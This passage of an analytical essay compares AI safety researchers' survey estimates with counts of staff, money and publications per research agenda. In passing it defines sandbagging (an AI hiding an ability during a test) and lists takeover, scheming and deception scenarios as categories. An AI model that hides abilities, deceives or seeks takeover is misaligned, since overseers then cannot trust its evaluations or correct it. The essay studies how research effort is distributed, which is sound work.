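McAleese's technical list includes 90 FTEs at large AI companies: 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and five at Meta. Olson's March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggests that everyone working on safety at the companies might fit on one transatlantic flight. That could be a few hundred people, several times McAleese's figure. Arb Research estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of staff at each of five companies, and less than 1% at one of them.

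A broader definition would produce a much larger number. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 FTEs are "in some sense" working on what it calls iterative alignment, which means repeatedly adjusting a model's behaviour until it does what its developers want. Much of this happens in post-training, the stage that turns a newly trained model into a usable product. Delaney and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its further training. Researchers first developed it for safety, but it also makes chatbots more helpful, so a company would have commercial reasons to use it anyway. Whether these 500 count as safety staff affects the total more than any error in counting the specialist teams.

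The companies' spending on safety is even less clear. According to Arb Research, Google DeepMind spent £1.3 billion in 2024, excluding most of the cost of its work, such as the computing for its Gemini models. If 3% of that went to safety, it would be £39 million, more than all the technical grants Open Philanthropy had made that year by October. It is unknown how any of the companies divides its safety budget among agendas, so a ranking of agendas by money could look very different if it included these budgets.

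Delaney and colleagues tried to fill part of this gap by considering what companies stand to gain from each kind of research. A company has more reason to pay for work that improves its reputation, helps it comply with regulation or makes its products more useful. They expected these incentives to remain weak in three areas with few or no company papers:

- multi-agent safety
- safety by design, such as formal proofs that a system will behave in certain ways
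- model organisms of misalignment, which are simple AI systems that researchers build to show deception or other worrying behaviour

Control also had no papers, but it was not on this list. By late 2025, Anthropic had a control team and a Google DeepMind team also worked on control. This fits the analysis, but one case is weak support, and the method gives no amounts.

These staff figures all predate the AI agent incidents of summer 2026, so they can't show whether companies then moved safety researchers to security work. They also leave out work that AI systems do, as Arb Research notes beside its percentages. If AI systems take over more of the research, a team of 20 could do much more without growing. Each team's computing power use would then be a better measure of effort, but companies don't break down the spending that includes it.

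## Whether survey answers can be set beside effort

Anyone with both the survey answers and the counts of staff, money and publications can look for mismatches between them. In 2020, for example, respondents gave war a median share of at least 10% of the risk, but none of the lists of safety research has a category for preventing war. To turn such a mismatch into an argument that the field misallocates its effort, someone would need four premises:

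1. The surveys record the credences of the people who direct the effort.
2. The categories in the surveys match the categories in the counts.
3. The counts use suitable units and date from about the same time as the surveys.
4. Effort should be proportional to credence.

If all four were true, a gap between a scenario's share of the risk and its share of the effort would be a mistake by the field's own standards.

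### Who directs the effort

A handful of funders and companies make most of the large decisions. Coefficient Giving supplied about $400 million of the roughly $550 million in philanthropic funding listed for 2025, so its grantmakers' opinions matter far more than the median survey respondent's. The 2020 survey invited people from Open Philanthropy, as the funder was then called, but the published results don't show how they answered.

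Arb Research collected the probabilities of "AI doom" stated by leaders of five large AI companies, along with rough upper limits on the share of each company's staff who work in safety teams.

| Leaders' stated probability of doom | Safety teams' share of staff |
|---|---|
| 25% | Under 5% |
| 20% | Under 1% |
| More than 5% | Under 3% |
| About 2% | Under 3% |
| About 0% | Under 2% |

The company leaders disagree about as widely as safety researchers do. Their stated probabilities also don't reliably predict what share of their staff works on safety, since the company whose leader gave the second-highest probability has the lowest upper limit on that share. The true shares could be in a different order, because a company listed as "under 5%" might be at 1%.

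Leaders may not control research as closely as this comparison assumes. Arb Research finds it difficult to treat OpenAI as a single agent. It quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that he very rarely gets to decide what anyone works on and that researchers are "going to work on what they're going to work on". If so, researchers' own beliefs influence which projects they choose, although managers still decide how many safety researchers to hire and how much computing power they get.

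Someone could drop this premise and argue instead that funders and companies should defer to safety researchers' probability estimates. That argument would need evidence that the researchers judge the risks better than the people in charge do, which a survey of their opinions cannot provide.

### Matching scenarios to agendas

The 2020 survey divided the risk by cause, but the counts mostly divide effort by method. The table below is one attempt to match them, using publication counts from Arb Research's review for the year to November 2025.

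| Scenario in the 2020 survey | Agendas that fit it best | Papers and posts |
|---|---|---|
| A single system takes over | Control, corrigibility, agent foundations | 51 |
| Many systems seek influence | Tests for deception, scheming and sandbagging | 29 |
| Easily measured goals | Reinforcement learning safety, assistance games, mild optimisation | 20 |
| War | None | 0 |
| Misuse | Unlearning, safeguards, tests of weapons knowledge, protection of open-weight models | 35 |

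Agent foundations is the theory of how agents reason and make decisions. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. In an assistance game, an AI has to work out what a person wants. Mild optimisation means having an AI settle for a good result instead of pushing a measure to its limit. Unlearning removes knowledge or behaviour from a trained model. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model.

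The table leaves out interpretability, which has 202 publications and could help with any of the three misalignment scenarios. Assigning those publications to any one scenario would put that scenario first by a wide margin, so this choice affects the ranking more than anything else in the table. Easily measured goals, for example, would rise from 20 publications to 222.

Dividing interpretability into smaller agendas doesn't solve the problem. *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), a page on the website for Arb Research's Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, lists three publications on using simple interpretability tools for practical safety problems. One is about auditing models for hidden objectives, which would help against systems that secretly seek influence. Another presents a strategy against gradual disempowerment, which resembles the scenario about easily measured goals. The third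 sets out the general approach. The page estimates that 30 to 60 FTEs work on the agenda, but there is no sensible way to divide them between the two scenarios.

Unlearning is just as hard to classify. Developers could use it to remove a model's knowledge of virology or hacking, which would reduce misuse, but Arb Research suggests they might also use it to remove tendencies towards deception or power-seeking. Unlearning accounts for 18 of the 35 publications under misuse, so moving it to another category would leave 17.

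Arb Research has also linked agendas to technical problems, such as the possibility that a superintelligent system could fool its human supervisors. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) lists 13 problems, with 128 links to agendas in total. The review covers about 70 agendas, so the average agenda is linked to nearly two problems. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology* explains that researchers may form an agenda because they share a method, an aim or social ties, so there is no reason to expect agendas to correspond to causes of catastrophe.

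Evaluations are an extreme case. The previous year's edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, linked them to none of the problems, although at least 100 full-time equivalents worked on them. It called them "a barometer for risk" and described them as arguably not safety work themselves, but a useful input to it. The results of evaluations could inform decisions about almost any scenario.

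The zero for war omits people who are trying to prevent one. Arb Research's review leaves out policy and strategy, and much of the relevant work is done by diplomats and defence officials, who would never appear on a list of AI safety organisations. For example, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the future of national security* reports a survey that asked about loss of control and the military use of AI. In its breakdown of respondents' government experience, the Defense Department accounts for 47% and the State Department for 36%. Police and intelligence agencies also work against terrorists who might misuse AI. How much of this work concerns AI is unknown, so counting every defence official would be as misleading as counting none.

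Headcounts have the same difficulty. A reader of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* asked whether its totals covered only misalignment or also other AI risks. McAleese replied that most of the technical staff worked on subjects such as language model alignment, jailbreaks and robustness, which are relevant to both misalignment and misuse.

Surveys that asked about agendas are easier to match with the counts because both concern lines of research, though some of their categories differ. O'Brien and colleagues listed monitoring of AI agents separately from control mechanisms for untrusted models, but noted that the two overlap. McAleese put ten FTEs at Redwood Research under control, so they could belong to an area that ranked fourth in the IAPS survey or one that ranked 15th.

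### Old credences and new counts

The scenario shares date from August 2020, and none of the later surveys repeated the question. More than three-quarters of the technical staff on McAleese's list work at organisations that he dates to 2021 or later, including all 222 FTEs under interpretability and evaluations. The evaluation organisations all date from 2023. Some of these people may have done similar work elsewhere in 2020, but their current employers could not have been in the 2020 survey's sampling frame.

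Some organisations from 2020 have since closed or changed direction. The Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024. McAleese's technical list includes MIRI for agent foundations work until 2024, and his other list includes it for advocacy from then on. Setting the 2020 shares beside the 2025 headcounts would therefore compare one group's opinions with the jobs of a largely different group.

For agendas, the surveys and the measures of effort are much closer in date. AE Studio ran its survey within the period that Delaney and colleagues' count of company papers covers, and the IAPS survey closed about six months before McAleese's headcount.

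Paper counts are an unsuitable unit for this comparison, even when the dates are closer. In a discussion of Delaney and colleagues' count, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that counting papers was not a good strategy. He thought research outside the companies had probably contributed more to safety in total. Another commenter said they would not be surprised to find more than 90 outside papers on unlearning alone, compared with the 80 company papers on all subjects.

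The amount of academic research that counts as safety work is even less certain. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a forum post, starts from an estimate of 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI. It then estimates the relevant share as:

(C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of AI work that aims to make systems more capable, and CS is the part of that work that also helps short-term safety. S is the share that is directly about short-term safety, and SL is the part of that work that also helps long-term safety. The post acknowledges that none of these values is obvious.

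If C is 90%, CS is 5%, S is 2% and SL is 10%, the relevant share is 0.65%, or 585 of 90,000 academics. Raising SL to 20% would double this to 1,170, so changing one guess can add about as many people as McAleese's entire technical list of safety organisations.

### Whether effort should follow credence

Dividing effort in proportion to credence is not a neutral standard, because the best use of the next dollar also depends on what it can achieve, and some research may do harm. A commenter on Arb Research's review thought control work was largely increasing the danger by making early warning signs less likely. Someone who agreed would want no money spent on control, however likely they thought an AI takeover was.

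The Summit question avoids this assumption, but attendees' answers already reflect their impression of current effort. Someone who compared the answers with a headcount and concluded that human takeover is doubly neglected would be counting the same shortage twice. If somebody did a headcount using the Summit's categories, it could show whether the attendees' impression was accurate.

### The attention given to superintelligence

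The 2020 team made its own comparison and found that respondents considered a takeover by a single system no more likely than the other scenarios, though that scenario had received far more scrutiny.

This comparison avoids several of the problems above, and the dates also fit. It concerns how thoroughly people had analysed each scenario, not how much they had done to prevent it, so scenarios don't have to be matched with research agendas. Nobody measured the scrutiny, but the difference was obvious without a count, since one scenario had been covered in a well-known book and most of the others in blog posts.

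The comparison does not show that the earlier attention was a mistake. More than two-thirds of respondents had lowered their estimate for this scenario since entering the field. If years of scrutiny led them to do so, the scrutiny worked and partly explains why the shares were similar in 2020. The reason to study the other scenarios is that their shares had been tested much less. Some writers were already doing this when the results came out in June 2021. Andrew Critch and Paul Christiano had recently published new accounts of how AI might lead to disaster, and AI Impacts had collected such stories.

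### The claim that evaluations lack money

O'Brien and colleagues describe dangerous-capability evaluations as "still undercapitalized relative to [their] importance". They acknowledge that AI companies, specialist organisations and government institutes already work on them. They mention $25 million in Open Philanthropy grants for testing AI agents on realistic tasks, two and a half times the extra sum the survey asked respondents to consider. But they do not compare each area's ratings with what funders already spend on it.

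The ratings give the claim some support. If another $10 million would bring significant progress on an important problem, a funder could reasonably call the area short of money whatever its current budget. But nearly every respondent said this about at least one area, which doesn't help a funder choose between areas.

In their written answers, five of the 31 respondents who prioritised these approaches said that a lack of funding for top talent was the main obstacle. The others may have seen different obstacles or left the question blank.

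O'Brien and colleagues also argue, without relying on the ratings, that developers may invest too little in finding hidden abilities because they can have an incentive to understate what a model can do to meet regulatory standards. This is a plausible reason to expect a shortage, but the size of the shortage is still unknown. Evaluations are among the best-supplied agendas by the available counts.

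More money would not fix every shortage. In their advice to governments, O'Brien and colleagues list other reasons for gaps in research, including a lack of specialists and researchers' limited access to advanced models. A better survey would show respondents current spending in each area, ask them to divide a further $10 million, and record what they thought was holding each area back.

### Whether preference follows employment

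The alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey rated evaluations and interpretability highest, and these also have the most staff of the agendas McAleese counted separately. Researchers may have moved into the agendas they considered promising, or they may have come to favour the agendas they were already working on, perhaps because they knew more about them or needed them to continue.

The second effect alone could produce a ranking. Suppose everyone rates their own agenda 5 out of 5 and every other agenda 3. If 40% of respondents work on interpretability and 5% on theory, interpretability will average 3.8 and theory 3.1. The ranking would then reflect only how many respondents work on each agenda, not which agenda is better. If each agenda's average included only ratings from people who work on something else, both would score 3.

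This test requires knowing which agenda each respondent works on. If the public data from Berg and colleagues include this, anybody could make the comparison. If not, a new survey would need one extra question. O'Brien and colleagues likewise suggest that future surveys ask respondents for their areas of expertise and include the answers in the analysis.

Even this test would not be conclusive, because outsiders know less about an agenda than the people who work on it. Following the same researchers over several years would be better evidence. If they rated interpretability highly before they took jobs in it, they probably took the jobs because of that preference, but if their ratings rose only afterwards, the work probably changed their preferences. The strongest evidence would come from a training programme that randomly assigned equally qualified applicants to different agendas and later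 asked all of them to rate the whole list.

Theoretical foundations scored low in the IAPS survey even among people who chose to rate that area, which is evidence against the simplest version of the employment explanation. Theory also had some representation among AE Studio's respondents, at least one of whom came from the Causal Incentives Working Group, whose subject O'Brien and colleagues class as theoretical. Employment may have widened the gap between theory and the leading agendas, but it probably doesn't explain all of it.

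### Comparisons that hold roughly

Several known biases push a comparison in a predictable direction.

| Bias | Direction |
|---|---|
| Everyone rates every agenda and favours their own | Large agendas look more promising, so the current division of effort looks justified |
| Only an agenda's specialists rate it | Its ratings rise, so it looks neglected if it has few staff |
| Headcounts leave out many university researchers | Agendas popular with academics look neglected |
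| Counts leave out defence and security agencies | Work against war and misuse looks neglected |
| Publication counts leave out companies' unpublished work | Safeguards look neglected |
| Respondents in 2020 put some misalignment scenarios under "other" | The risk from misalignment looks smaller, so work on it looks excessive |
| Someone counts all interpretability as work on misalignment | Work on misalignment looks excessive |

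Most of these biases make some area look neglected when it may not be. A finding that an agenda gets substantial effort is therefore more reliable than a finding that it gets too little, because a more complete search would usually find more people working on it. Evaluations had high ratings and a large share of the counted effort in 2024 and 2025. Fairly large errors in the counts would not change this agreement, but it doesn't show whether evaluations should now get more or less effort.

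Respondents in both surveys rated theory low, and few people work on it, so there is no obvious mismatch here either by the field's own standards. This comparison doesn't test whether those standards are right.

Multi-agent safety is the clearest candidate for a mismatch between survey answers and effort. All six of its areas ranked in the IAPS survey's top 18, yet McAleese lists only 11 FTEs working on it. Arb Research's review has 24 publications on aligning several AI systems with one another, or 62 counting all of its multi-agent section. Both numbers are far below the totals for evaluations and interpretability.

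Two of the biases in the table would exaggerate this gap. Only a few people rated each area, all of them from within the field, and universities do much of the research on how multiple agents interact. For multi-agent safety to equal evaluations, which have 100 FTEs, McAleese would have to have missed 89 FTEs, only about one in a thousand of the academics in the forum post's estimate. The gap is therefore reasonably good evidence about AI safety organisations and much weaker evidence about research as a whole.
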